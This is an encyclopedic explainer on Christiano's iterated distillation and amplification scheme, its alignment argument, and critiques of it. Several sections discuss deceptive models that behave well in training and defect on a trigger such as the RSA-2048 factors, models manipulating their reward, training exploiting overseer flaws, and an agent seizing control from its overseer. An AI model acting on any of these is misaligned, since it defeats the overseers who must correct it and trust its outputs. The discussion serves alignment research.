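# The amplified overseer in Paul Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification

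## How a human and copies of a model form an overseer

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a method for training AI systems on tasks that people can neither perform nor judge well by themselves. The AI researcher Paul Christiano developed it between 2016 and 2018, first in blog posts and then in a set of experiments at OpenAI. Its central device is the amplified overseer: a human who works on a problem with the help of many copies of the current AI model. The answers or judgments that come out of this joint work train the next model, copies of which then help the same human in the next round. Christiano wanted a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors while keeping them aligned, by which he means that they try to do what the user wants, even if they sometimes do it badly. (His earlier word was "benign".)

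Every training method needs a signal that separates good behaviour from bad. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where that signal could come from. In Go, a short program can check who won. For labelling images or driving a car well, a person can demonstrate the task or rate the attempts. But a single person can't demonstrate tasks like setting economic policy or managing the security of a very large computer network, and can't take in enough of what the system observes to rate its attempts. Learning from results alone would be very slow, because economic growth, for example, takes several years to provide some evidence about a policy.

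Developers often use a proxy instead, something easy to measure that tends to accompany what they want. Under hard optimization, the proxy stops tracking the goal. User-reported satisfaction, for example, is a reasonable stand-in for benefit to society until a system is trained to maximize it. The system may then learn to maintain a false appearance of benefit or manipulate users into giving high ratings. A more cautious approach is to train the model to copy what a person would do, which keeps it close to ordinary human behaviour but also to ordinary human ability. IDA is meant to avoid this choice. Christiano and Amodei, presenting the method for OpenAI, describe it as a way for humans to supervise such tasks indirectly.

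### The training loop

Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme uses the example of a personal assistant. A human, H, first trains a model, A[0], by some narrow technique such as imitation, so that A[0] writes emails and arranges meetings much as H would. A[0] has no abilities that H lacks, but it runs much faster, and H can run many copies of it at once. H hands one copy the client's recurring team meeting, another the lunch order and a third the household budget, then reviews the results and decides. The amplification step consists of building this system from H, the copies and aids such as external memory, which Cotra writes as Amplify(H, A[0]). The system is slower and more expensive than A[0], but it makes better decisions.

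Distillation comes next. Amplify(H, A[0]) takes over the job of training, and a new model, A[1], learns to produce quickly what the larger system worked out slowly. H then works with copies of A[1], and Amplify(H, A[1]) trains A[2]. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, puts the loop on one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

The loop doesn't need A[0] to be close to human level, though Cotra assumes this for convenience. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the model starts out answering at random, so the amplified system is at first just H working alone. The model learns to copy the simple answers that H can give unaided. H can then break slightly harder questions into simple ones that the model can answer. The model learns the answers to these harder questions too, and the process repeats. At each point the amplified system is only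 modestly better than the model, but that is enough for training.

Christiano gave a worked example of amplification in 2016. The model A is asked directly whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and it answers "I don't know." The human H has twenty seconds to answer the same question and may consult A as often as time allows. H asks how to measure solubility, and A answers that one finds how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H then asks how much salt dissolves in a litre, and A answers 360 grams. H asks the same about sugar, and A answers two kilograms. H divides the second figure by the first and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

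A supplied every fact in that answer but could not have produced the answer alone. H worked out which questions to ask and how to use the replies. Writers on IDA call this decomposition, which means splitting a hard question into easier ones that can each be answered separately, then recombining the answers. If distillation works, the next model gives the solubility comparison in a single step. H then needs only one question for it instead of three, and can use the remaining questions to attempt something harder.

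The 2018 implementation follows the same pattern with more bookkeeping. For each sampled question, H poses a fixed number of subquestions, the model answers each, and H composes a final answer. Because human time is scarce, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model, H′, to predict which subquestions H would pose and how H would combine the replies. H′ then stands in for H and generates most of the training data. It needs far fewer examples than the main model, since it only has to learn how to take a problem apart and put it back together. It also needs constant updating, because the replies it has to react to change as the main model improves. The main model, for its part, sees only questions and final answers, so it need not solve a problem by the route that H took and may find a shortcut that treats the problem whole. (The experiments used simple algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written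 program in the place of H.)

### Who improves, and what to call the result

The helpers change from one round of IDA to the next, but H remains the same person with the same abilities. Descriptions of IDA can easily give the impression that H gets smarter. Cotra writes that the amplified system "takes over the role of H", and one forum reader accordingly proposed correcting her pseudocode so that each round replaced H with Amplify(H, A). Another reader pointed out that H is a human being and can't be assigned a new value.

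H does not have to be present for every question. A stand-in such as H′ can take H's place to save human time, and it is supposed to do what H would have done. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that the model itself can play H for a fixed fraction of the time, or more often when it is confident and less often when it is uncertain.

Sources write the amplified overseer in different notations, which has added to the confusion. Cotra's Amplify(H, A[n]) shows both the human and the round of training, and the other notations translate into it as follows.

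| Notation | Where it appears | Translation into Amplify(H, A[n]) |
|---|---|---|
| A⁺ | Christiano's 2016 writing | A is A[n]; the notation leaves H out |
| Hᴬ | Christiano's 2017 writing | H is H; the superscript A is A[n] |
| Amplify(H, A[n]) | Cotra's summary | – |
| Amplifyᴴ(X) | Christiano and colleagues | X is A[n], under continuous training |
| Amp(M) | Hubinger | M is A[n]; the notation leaves H out |

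The first two rows are easy to confuse because Christiano changed the meaning of A⁺. In 2016 it meant the slow system of human and helpers, but in 2017 he used it for the fast model, A[n+1], that learns from that system.

The phrase "amplified overseer" seems to have come from Christiano's readers. It appears in forum comments addressed to him and in a newsletter summary of Hubinger's work on checking models for unacceptable behaviour. Christiano described the scheme using the symbols above, or just "overseer" for whoever supplies the training signal, and the 2018 paper uses "composite system". *Iterated amplification*, a wiki page about his research agenda, lists "overseer" and "bandwidth of the overseer" among the terms he often uses.

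### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, was a working precedent for Christiano's loop. His October 2017 post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* describes the two functions that the program learns. The function p predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and v predicts who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game with p and v as guides. The search picks better moves than p would alone, so the program trains p on the search results, and a better p makes the next search stronger. The search is the amplification step, and training p is the distillation step. The process settles when p already predicts the result of the search.

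Go, however, has rules that determine who won. Charlie Steiner pointed out in a comment on Christiano's 2019 reposting of the piece that someone wins a simulated game even if both sides play at random, and that this result keeps p from drifting away from reality. IDA has no such check, because there is no external measure of a good answer to a policy question. Christiano and colleagues write that the standard is "implicit in the way that the human coordinates the copies", a process that involves value judgments as well as facts. Another commenter asked whether IDA isn't also grounded, since H answers without help at the bottom of the process. Steiner agreed that it is grounded when gathering training data, but not in the longer chains of reasoning built on top. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable, and said that this was part of the reason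 for running the 2018 experiments.

The comparison with AlphaGo Zero can also obscure the difference between capability and alignment. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people usually measure a Go program's success on one axis, without separating what it can do from what it is trying to do. An assistant can improve on one and get worse on the other. This is why Christiano did not propose using tree search outside Go. He wrote that a strong search for a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, whereas letting an already aligned system think for longer might.

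### Demonstrator or judge

So far the overseer has mostly acted as a demonstrator, working out answers that the model learns to reproduce. Hubinger calls this imitative amplification, and the 2018 experiments used it. The overseer can also judge answers or actions that the model suggests. It uses its helpers to assess each one, and the model learns to maximize the assessment as a reward. Hubinger treats this approval-based amplification as a separate proposal.

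In the solubility example, a demonstrator would give the next model the sentence about sugar being six times more soluble. A judge would wait for the model's own attempt, then ask its helpers for the two quantities and use them to mark the attempt. The word "overseer" suits only the judge because, as one reader of Cotra's summary remarked, a demonstrator doesn't oversee anything.

Christiano doubted that people can put consistent absolute numbers on the value of actions, and suggested that the overseer compare two proposed actions, a and a′. The comparison C(a, a′) is a number that is positive if a is better, and swapping the proposals flips its sign. In his example, an overseer evaluates a cup of coffee by estimating how happy Alice will be in a year with it and without it, then subtracting. The result is mostly noise, because the errors in the two estimates are much larger than the effect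 of the coffee. Comparing the two options directly might avoid this problem. Two copies of the model can then compete, each proposing an action and receiving as its reward the amount by which the overseer prefers that action to the other.

The risks depend on whether the model is trained to imitate the overseer or to win its approval. Imitation gives the model a fixed target, while training for approval pushes it to find whatever the overseer approves of, including things approved by mistake. One commenter on Cotra's summary thought the imitation version safe and the reward version unsafe, and asked for standard names to distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward. Christiano has also argued that giving up reinforcement learning (training by reward) could make a system much less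 competitive with other AI systems.

### How far amplification can reach

Even if every round works as intended, repeated rounds may get stuck before they can produce some abilities. Christiano introduced two terms for this problem in 2016. Both apply to a class of policies, or rules that map inputs to outputs, that developers can run efficiently, such as everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. A policy C is *reachable* from A if a chain of one or more steps within the class leads from A to C, where the amplification of each policy is at least as good as the next policy. An *obstruction* is a division of the class into a lower and an upper part such that no policy in the lower part amplifies into anything as good as a policy in the upper part. If a policy is unreachable, some obstruction explains why.

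Christiano constructed an artificial example to show that obstructions exist. In it, H's brain contains a random function of bit strings, H can take in one bit per second, and the only way to evaluate the function is to ask H. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, no number of rounds will give the function's value on a string of N + 1 bits. This hardly matters if the function is just noise, but it would matter a good deal if the function held information needed for accurate predictions, since a rival system with that information would do better.

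In Christiano's more realistic example, H must write a very good textbook on general relativity, despite working for only one day at a time and never having encountered calculus. Perhaps nothing H could read in a day would make H understand the theory. The understanding would then have to be spread across a great many copies of H, who must write sentences that convey the theory correctly even though none of them understands it. Christiano said this "sounds like a hard problem."

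The copies of H in that example come from unrolling the loop. The first amplified system is H working without useful help. The second is H consulting a model of the first, so H is consulting imitations of H. Each later system reduces to a larger arrangement of the same human. One commenter calculated the size of this arrangement for a simple case in which the initial helper is no use and H consults two copies of the model in each round. The first trained model then imitates one human, the second imitates 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, the third imitates 1 + 2 × 3 = 7, and the model after n rounds imitates 2ⁿ − 1. After ten rounds, the model imitates 1,023 people, and H may well consult thousands of copies rather than two.

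The limit of this process is HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), in which a human answers questions with access to helpers, each of whom is the same human with the same kind of helpers, without end. Hubinger describes it as a massive tree of humans. In a stronger variant, the helpers persist, so the human can ask them follow-up questions. No computer could run HCH, and according to Hubinger, imitative amplification reaches it only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. HCH is useful as a test of what this training can achieve. If HCH could not write the textbook, no amount of training a model to imitate amplified overseers will produce one that can, except by accident.

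### What it costs, and the version with one model

An overseer made of thousands of model calls sounds ruinously expensive. The finished model is no dearer to run than any other model of its size, so the expense falls on training. In 2017 Christiano broke the extra cost into factors and gave an example of values he would be happy with:

10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%

The 10% is the slowdown from learning a reward and from making the model robust, for instance by also training it on inputs chosen to make it fail. The 0.01% is how often the overseer is consulted during training, which is once for every 10,000 calls to the model. The 1000 is the ratio of the resources needed to run the overseer to those needed to run the model. Multiplying the last two figures gives another 10%, for a total of 20%.

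These values are hopes, not measurements, and the total is very sensitive to the middle one. Elsewhere in the same discussion, Christiano mentions consulting the overseer once per hundred calls. With the other values unchanged, the overhead would then be 10% + 1% × 1000, or 1,010%, and training would take about eleven times the resources it would without the scheme. The method therefore depends on learning a lot from few consultations, and it needs devices like H′ to do so.

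Training N separate models one after another would multiply the training time by roughly N, and Christiano thought the scheme unworkable unless developers could avoid this. They could start each model from the trained state of its predecessor. More drastically, they could replace the whole sequence with a single model that trains continuously while copies of it help the human produce the training signal. Christiano considered this version more practical and closer to how people do machine learning. The 2018 experiments use it, though they train the model by imitation instead of reward.

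When the overseer is a judge, the single model helps define its own reward. Christiano saw that this allows what he called "unattractive equilibria", in which the model manipulates the reward function and the manipulated reward function rewards manipulation. Training would then give the model no incentive to return to helping honestly. He proposed that H should sometimes decide without relying on the model, or that training should sometimes use an older version of the model as the helper. He admitted that both remedies in effect bring back the sequence of separate models, though perhaps with less overhead. Using a single model also makes it harder to control how quickly its capabilities grow. With separate models, developers can check that each is only a little more capable than the last, but Christiano saw no straightforward way to do the same for one model that trains continuously.

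## The argument that the overseer stays aligned as models improve

Christiano's case that IDA keeps models aligned is an argument by induction. It starts from something aligned and tries to show that no later step loses the property:

1. H is aligned.
2. If A[n] is aligned, so is Amplify(H, A[n]).
3. If Amplify(H, A[n]) is aligned, so is the model A[n+1] that it trains.

If these hold, every model in the sequence is aligned, however capable it becomes. The first model learns from H alone, so it falls under the third step. The argument does not require an unaided person to supervise a system far beyond human ability, because H works only with copies of a model that earlier rounds have already made trustworthy.

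A second induction concerns ability. Christiano assumed that amplification can improve on a model at any level of ability, that better helpers never make an overseer worse, and that a trained model can do anything its overseer can do, provided its learning algorithm can learn it. The models then keep improving until the learning algorithm is the only limit. The overseer stays ahead of the model it trains because it has many helpers and far more time to think. Christiano called both inductions plausible and said that nobody had yet formalized either.

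Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, breaks the argument into three assumptions. Distillation must produce a fast model that behaves as its overseer would have, without losing anything important that the overseer values. Amplification must combine many calls to an aligned model into a larger system that is still aligned. And at least some people must be able to go on amplifying without limit. This last assumption depends on a threshold of general ability above which a person with similarly able assistants and enough memory and time can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could. Cotra considers the three assumptions necessary but probably not sufficient.

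Christiano argues that alignment should survive the second and third steps because systems don't become misaligned just by becoming more capable. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, which the design is meant to avoid. A model trained to maximize reported satisfaction is under pressure to manipulate the reports. When a person hands the lunch order to one assistant and the meeting schedule to another, the combined system gets more done without putting anyone under that kind of pressure. If Christiano is right, a critic should be able to identify where the bad pressure enters. Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Stuart Armstrong and Wei Dai each tried to do so or questioned whether alignment carries over from one step to the next.

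Distillation is the most obvious step at which alignment could fail, since training a neural network is itself a powerful optimization process, and Christiano agreed. In March 2017 he gave the basic strategy "perhaps as high as 50%" odds of eventually producing aligned, state-of-the-art systems that learn by trial and reward without planning over an explicit model of the world. The estimate did not cover systems that plan extensively, which he expected to be a sticking point. He named robustness as the largest technical uncertainty, meaning whether a model that behaves well in training also avoids harmful behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

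### How errors compound

The induction treats alignment as certain at each step, but a real model will be aligned only with high probability. Suppose each copy of A[n] fails once in a million answers, H consults 1,000 copies for each question, and a single failure spoils the result. The overseer then fails with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

Suppose also that distillation is perfect, so that A[n+1] fails exactly as often as the overseer that trained it. One round later, H consults 1,000 copies that each fail 0.1% of the time, and the new overseer fails with probability

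1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

After another round, failure is practically certain. Starting with a more reliable model only delays failure, because each round multiplies a small error rate by about a thousand.

Christiano proposed reliability amplification as a remedy in October 2016. The system draws three copies instead of one. The copies discuss the problem, each proposes an action, and each votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system then picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

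Let ε be the chance that a copy is bad. The probability that at least two of the three are bad is about 3ε². A single bad copy matters more, because its probability is about 3ε. If the two good copies can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the group picks the bad proposal a third of the time and fails at rate ε, no better than one copy. If they can always tell, the failure rate falls to about 3ε². With ε at one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. An overseer that consults 1,000 such groups then fails about three times in a billion, far less often than a single copy did at the start. On these optimistic assumptions, the error rate falls each round if ε starts below about one in 3,000.

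Ordinary computers use the same method, running a calculation three times and taking the majority result. But the working machines can agree because a calculation has one right answer, while a question put to an assistant may have many. Christiano gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where voting can't bring the error rate below 1% if the copies that find good answers can't recognize each other's answers as good. Voting is even harder on a long task, because three good copies may have three different plans, and choosing one copy's first step commits the group to that copy. The copies must also have similar ability, since a much more intelligent bad copy could mislead the other two. Arguing also leaves the copies less time to work on the problem, so each vote reduces their capability somewhat. Christiano hoped that amplification would add more capability than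 voting removes, and thought this "quite plausible but definitely not a sure thing."

A more basic difficulty is that copies of one trained network may all fail on the same question for the same reason, and voting helps to the extent that the copies fail independently. One reader objected that three identical agents can't usefully check each other. Christiano's model avoids this by treating each copy as either bad or good, and defining a good copy as one that is good on every input. He treated inputs that make a mostly good copy fail as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

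Suppose one failure in ten is common to all the copies, and voting catches every failure that affects only one copy. Voting then can't bring the failure rate below a tenth of ε. If ε again starts at one in a million, the first overseer fails on 0.01% of questions, the second on about 1% and the third on about 70%, so voting delays the collapse by one round.

Even separately written programs share some errors, because an input that makes one fail is likely to be hard for the others too. AI systems may share more. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that shared weights, data and training processes may make their outputs more correlated than those of human researchers. It adds that optimization concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, adding reviewers of the same kind will help less than the simple calculation suggests.

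Training on rewards offers some protection against the overseer's mistakes that imitation doesn't. Christiano pointed out that an overseer that goes wrong 1% of the time changes the average reward by only 0.01, so training still strongly discourages very bad actions. This works if the mistakes are scattered, but if the overseer always makes the same mistake about the same kind of action, training can teach the model to exploit it.

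### Why corrigibility matters more than exact values

These calculations treat failure as all or nothing, but a system's values could shift a little in each round without any single round looking like a failure. Christiano addresses this in *Corrigibility* (2017), where he calls a system corrigible if it helps its users find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed, and leaves them in effective control. He concludes that his earlier arguments should have been about preserving corrigibility rather than alignment in general.

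Christiano's reason is that corrigibility may be self-correcting. Most agents would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so an agent with a distorted version of human values would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows those preferences only roughly, it can know that the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps lead back to the path, rather than crossing a balance beam. If so, IDA would need to start with a model that is close enough to corrigible, without anyone having to write down a full account of human values.

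The argument works only if the system is corrigible because the overseer wants it to be. An agent that shares the overseer's long-term goals might cooperate only because cooperation serves those goals, and a slight difference in values would then make the two adversaries. Even an agent with exactly the overseer's long-term values might take control from the overseer now to serve those values later. Christiano therefore favours agents that act on the overseer's current preferences, which include being told the truth and having an off button that works. He thinks these preferences are easy to predict. Even without a detailed theory of human values, a system can work out that people object to being deceived, and more capable systems should be better at working this out.

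If the ravine exists, this argument is a good answer to gradual drift, but it does much less to address sudden failure. Christiano concedes that a model trained to be corrigible may stop being corrigible on unfamiliar inputs, so corrigibility alone can't guarantee robustness. He also described the argument as "not at all formal".

### What the overseer has to know

A well-meaning overseer can still train a bad model if the overseer misses something the model knows. To prevent this, the overseer must be able to find out everything the model knows about how good a proposed action is, a requirement Christiano calls informed oversight. In one of his examples, a model defends a computer network. Its overseer may see every bit that crosses an interface and still not know that a particular sequence will let an attacker in.

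His 2016 post *Adequate oversight* models when an overseer's judgment makes a good training signal. In the favourable case, the overseer is better informed than the model: it has all the information the model had, and perhaps more. Let V be the true value of an action, and let the overseer's rating be its best estimate of V. The model has to guess what the rating will be, and probability theory then gives

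E[rating | model's information] = E[V | model's information],

where E stands for the expected value. The action that the model expects to earn the highest rating is therefore the action that it expects to be best. Suppose the model knows that one of two software patches leaves a security hole. An overseer who doesn't know this may prefer that patch because it runs faster, and will reward the model for installing it. An overseer who knows about the hole will not.

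The equation assumes that the model's knowledge consists of information it has received. A model that reasons also reaches conclusions, which an overseer with the same data may not have reached. Two engineers can look at the same program, and only the one who spends a day tracing its logic will know where it breaks. A model that searches through many possible actions may find one with an obvious argument in its favour and a decisive argument against it that the overseer would miss. More data won't close this gap, because the overseer has to be able to find the arguments that the model found. The many copies and the extra time are meant to make that possible.

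It isn't obvious that the helpers suffice, because training can give a model good instincts about which actions work without any chain of reasoning that the helpers could retrace. Christiano asked how to guarantee that the overseer's explicit procedure captures everything that training put into the model, and called the answer "very non-obvious."

One reader suggested a simpler policy of giving a low rating to any action the overseer doesn't understand. The model would then be no more capable than its overseer, but later rounds of amplification could make up for the lost capability. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. By the time the overseer can understand one of them, the model could be using even more sophisticated actions that the overseer doesn't understand, so a developer who forbids all such actions will lose to one who doesn't. However,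 he said the overseer needs to know only the facts the model knows, rather than understand everything about how it works. He suggested that a linear regression probably knows nothing its user doesn't, even though fitting one is much easier than choosing the coefficients by hand.

### Imitation, reward and inspection

The method of distillation partly determines how much the argument depends on informed oversight. Christiano prefers to train the model for the overseer's approval, so that it stays competitive. Hubinger is more sceptical of moving away from imitation. In his version, A[n+1] imitates the overseer, and the overseer's inspection of the model's internals provides a separate training signal.

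Training by imitation doesn't reward a model for finding answers that the overseer would overrate. Christiano thinks imitation still needs informed oversight, because a network can learn to give the right answers in training while pursuing an aim of its own, and then act on that aim later.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which Hubinger wrote after working on the problem at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance, shows why watching a model's behaviour may not reveal this. Suppose that each step carries the same unknown chance of unacceptable behaviour, with every value equally likely beforehand. After n acceptable steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable step in the next m is

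m / (n + m + 1).

If a model goes through a million training steps without failing and is then used for a million more, the chance of a failure in use is therefore about 50%. A deceptive model would be worse, since its failures would not be random. It might misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. Testers could not construct that input, but it could appear in use if somebody one day published the factors.

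Hubinger's proposal, which builds on an idea of Christiano's, is to let the tester describe a dangerous situation without producing it. The amplified overseer then estimates two quantities and multiplies them:

P(situation arises in use) × P(model behaves unacceptably, given the situation).

Training uses the product for the worst situation the tester can find as a penalty. The bar for acceptable behaviour is low, so honest mistakes and doing nothing useful both pass.

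The overseer's helpers are copies of the model under inspection, so a bad model could corrupt its own inspection. Hubinger would use an older, trusted version as the helper. When this version finds a problem, it searches back through the saved models to find where the problem began, and training restarts from just before then. To avoid being fooled, the overseer treats a model as suspect until the overseer can see enough of its workings to be confident in it. This protects against opaque models, but it requires a competitive model that is transparent enough to pass. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, and says the approach has little chance of working without a suitable method of making models transparent.

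One reader objected that the training process could exploit flaws in the overseer even if the model never looks for any. A line of thought about an unrelated subject might happen to trigger a mistake in the overseer's evaluation and earn a high reward, and training would then strengthen it. Inspecting the model for bad intentions wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model isn't trying to attack the overseer.

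Hubinger called this "definitely a real concern" but expected the training process to be much less intelligent than the model. The reader answered that even a simple training process would eventually find every flaw if it had enough computing power, and that IDA is supposed to benefit from smarter training methods as they arrive. Hubinger accepted the point about computing power but expected training to be slow and continuous, so that an amplified version of some earlier model could always oversee the current one and catch such a flaw as it developed. He said he would be fairly surprised if future methods were different. The reader was less sure, because people can sometimes improve things in jumps, so some algorithm must be able to do the same. Hubinger said that exactly how the overseer would look for attacks was "still a very open question."

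The two turned out to have different schemes in mind. Hubinger assumed that the model learns its answers by imitation, with inspection as a further safeguard, while the reader assumed that it learns them from rewards, as Christiano wanted. The reader was much more optimistic about Hubinger's version. Hubinger thought that inspection would help with rewards too, but only if the model can't learn to game the inspection. So his reply leaves the objection strongest against the version of distillation that Christiano thought necessary for competitiveness.

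### The requirement today

Google DeepMind has adopted a form of informed oversight as a goal for its safety work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines the aim of "amplified oversight" as a signal as good as one from a human overseer who "understood all of the reasons that the AI system produced the output" and could reflect on the decision without limit. Its example is a person trying to judge a move by the Go program AlphaGo. The definition does not specify how to produce this signal or require a human to take part in successive rounds. In the method the paper uses as an illustration, two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs to a human judge. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), also mainly from Google DeepMind, uses "amplified oversight" more loosely for combining people and AI to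 supervise systems that surpass human experts.

Like Christiano, Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to grow without large jumps, and they hope to reduce each question that is too hard to supervise to questions that people can supervise. They warn that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case developers would have to model the bias and correct for it. But they don't rely on alignment being preserved in every round. They treat good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as a separate problem, and they add monitoring and access controls in case the model is misaligned anyway.

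The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, has moved further from the original design. One of its researchers describes a plan in which mathematical analysis of the network takes over much of the amplified overseer's role in IDA. Developers would watch the network during training and record structure as it forms. They would use that record and the weights to estimate how often the model would behave catastrophically, then train the model to lower the estimate. Like Hubinger's penalty, the estimate is meant to include failures that have never appeared in a test. ARC wants to watch training because a finished network could in principle have workings that no feasible inspection would reveal.

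So far ARC has a method that estimates the average output of simple networks on random inputs more efficiently than running them on samples. It has no comparable result for the structure that training creates in a large model. Mechanistic anomaly detection, the part of the agenda closest to informed oversight, would determine whether an output looks good for the right reasons. It is "mostly on the back burner", and the researcher doubts that anyone at ARC can yet explain how it would work.

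## The objections that alignment is lost from one round to the next

In March 2018, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that IDA was doomed. In the announcement, *Prize for probable problems*, he asked critics to explore the natural fixes for any problem they raised and show why those fixes would keep failing. He also listed possible problems himself. Some parts of human thought may be too big to learn safely in one piece, yet impossible to split up. Amplification may magnify certain errors. Corrigibility may be incoherent or hard to learn, or it may not survive amplification. Informed oversight may be impossible, as may any guarantee about a model's worst-case behavior.

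The largest award, $5,000, went to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment. Eric Langlois received $3,000 and William Saunders $2,000. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the mathematician Stuart Armstrong wrote their own critiques that spring.

### Aligned parts and the whole they make up

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky starts from a claim he expected Christiano to accept, that a system can have aligned parts without being aligned. His model is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone who speaks only English follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. The room converses in Chinese, though the person inside understands none of it. If the room orders food, that person can't make the order reflect their own tastes. He argues that good people who operate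 a giant computer by hand are in the same position. Even if they are allowed to break the rules whenever they see fit, they can't tell whether the computation serves good or evil, so their goodness has no effect on it.

Christiano had described the unrolled overseer to Yudkowsky as people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, none of whom sees the whole problem. Yudkowsky asked how people who start the day knowing arithmetic and can master algebra by the end of it could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would let someone without calculus use it in an engineering design. If the group succeeds anyway, he argued, its members must in effect be running a program that understands the method even though they don't, and their good intentions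 don't carry over to that program.

Christiano's own example of a relativity textbook written by people who never learn calculus has the same structure. He worried about whether the group could write the book at all. Yudkowsky argues that success would also be alarming, because nobody in the group could explain what had produced it.

Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. His argument depends on keeping harmful optimization out of the system, and he agreed that aligned helpers can still carry it out together. For example, they might search for whatever output wins their approval, and the search might find ways to manipulate them. He and his critic therefore agree that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, but disagree about whether people can break hard thinking into small steps without using such a search.

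Whether alignment is lost may depend on how little time each worker has. One commenter accepted that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably match a single scientist working for a year. But the commenter doubted that a trillion scientists with ten minutes each could safely match the 100,000, because a newcomer can absorb what the others have found and add to it in a week but not in ten minutes. With only ten minutes each, the scientists would be "human transistors", and the knowledge would exist only in the pattern of messages. Another commenter was less sure that even a week would be enough, since a scientist might spend all of it catching up.

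Christiano thought that helpers could divide up knowledge as well as work. If a theory has to satisfy two constraints, one helper can keep track of each. He argued that anything people can formalize can be distributed this way, and that intuition only reaches the same conclusions faster. He still saw a danger in hypotheses that the helpers adopt for their predictive accuracy, since such a hypothesis might contain an optimizer with its own aims. But the optimizer would have to think about how to subvert the system, and Christiano hoped the helpers could divide the work of understanding that reasoning. This safeguard also relies on decomposition, so it works only if inspecting a hypothesis is easier to divide than the thinking that went into it, as Christiano expected.

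Christiano proposed to settle the matter by experiment and was optimistic about getting good demonstrations within one or two years. When a reader asked about the demonstrations two years later, he said he was happy with the progress overall but that it had been much slower than he had hoped.

### Imitation that falls short

Yudkowsky liked IDA's idea of exact imitation, because an exact copy of a decent person would be just as decent. Training by reward offers no comparable assurance. If a developer asks for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, it is easy to check that the program works and to count its moves. It is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as switching the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that transmits mobile phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem, in which a developer can train for X but has no simple test for the absence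 of every possible Y.

If the imitation isn't exact, the protection depends on how it differs from the original. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano whose IQ was five points lower, provided he knew that this was the only difference. If developers know only that people can't tell the copy from the original, they have no protection against differences that people can't detect. Yet imitating a person exactly is harder than outperforming them. Playing Go so much like the nineteenth-century master Shūsaku that a scholar can't tell the difference is harder than beating him. A system able to imitate a human exactly would therefore already be a superintelligence, and somebody would have to align it before IDA could begin.

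Christiano agreed with most of this and said that he had never planned to rely on perfect imitation. His imperfect copies could "mess up all over the place" as long as their mistakes made them less capable and not harmful in intent. To catch the hidden Y, he relied on informed oversight by a smarter overseer with some access to the model's internal workings, and on a search for situations in which the model would behave badly. He said that a proof that either was impossible would largely convince him that he was doomed. Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies to any version of IDA that gets its safety from imitation alone, and Christiano's version avoids it only by relying on two techniques that nobody had yet made work.

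They also discussed an older idea of Christiano's: training a million different predictors of human behaviour and testing them against real people wherever the predictors disagreed. Yudkowsky roughly estimated that removing the dishonest predictors could take 14 million samples, each requiring a day of someone's thinking. Christiano thought that far fewer would be enough, but he had already become pessimistic about the idea for other reasons. Yudkowsky could have accepted a roughly twentyfold slowdown, whereas Christiano considered even a tenfold slowdown "almost totally doomed". By Christiano's standard, the elevenfold training overhead of consulting the overseer once per hundred calls would already be too much.

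### Safe only while weak

In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong attacks the phrase "preserve alignment", though he has no real objection to distillation. A spam filter is aligned with its users as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. The same filter might not be aligned if it had that power. Armstrong grants that some process could probably make A[n+1] as well aligned as A[n], provided that it keeps to the tasks A[n] attempts, T[n], and the policies A[n] can choose among, P[n]. But developers build A[n+1] to do more than A[n], so they need it to be aligned on the tasks T[n+1] with the policies P[n+1], and a guarantee about T[n] and P[n] doesn't cover that.

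He had made the point earlier in *ALBA*, a post titled after a previous name for Christiano's scheme. In his example, a reward function matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. Each agent checks that its successor pursues this reward, and every check succeeds. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to create circumstances that nobody had imagined, in which the reward no longer matches human happiness, and it keeps maximizing the same reward as the agents before it.

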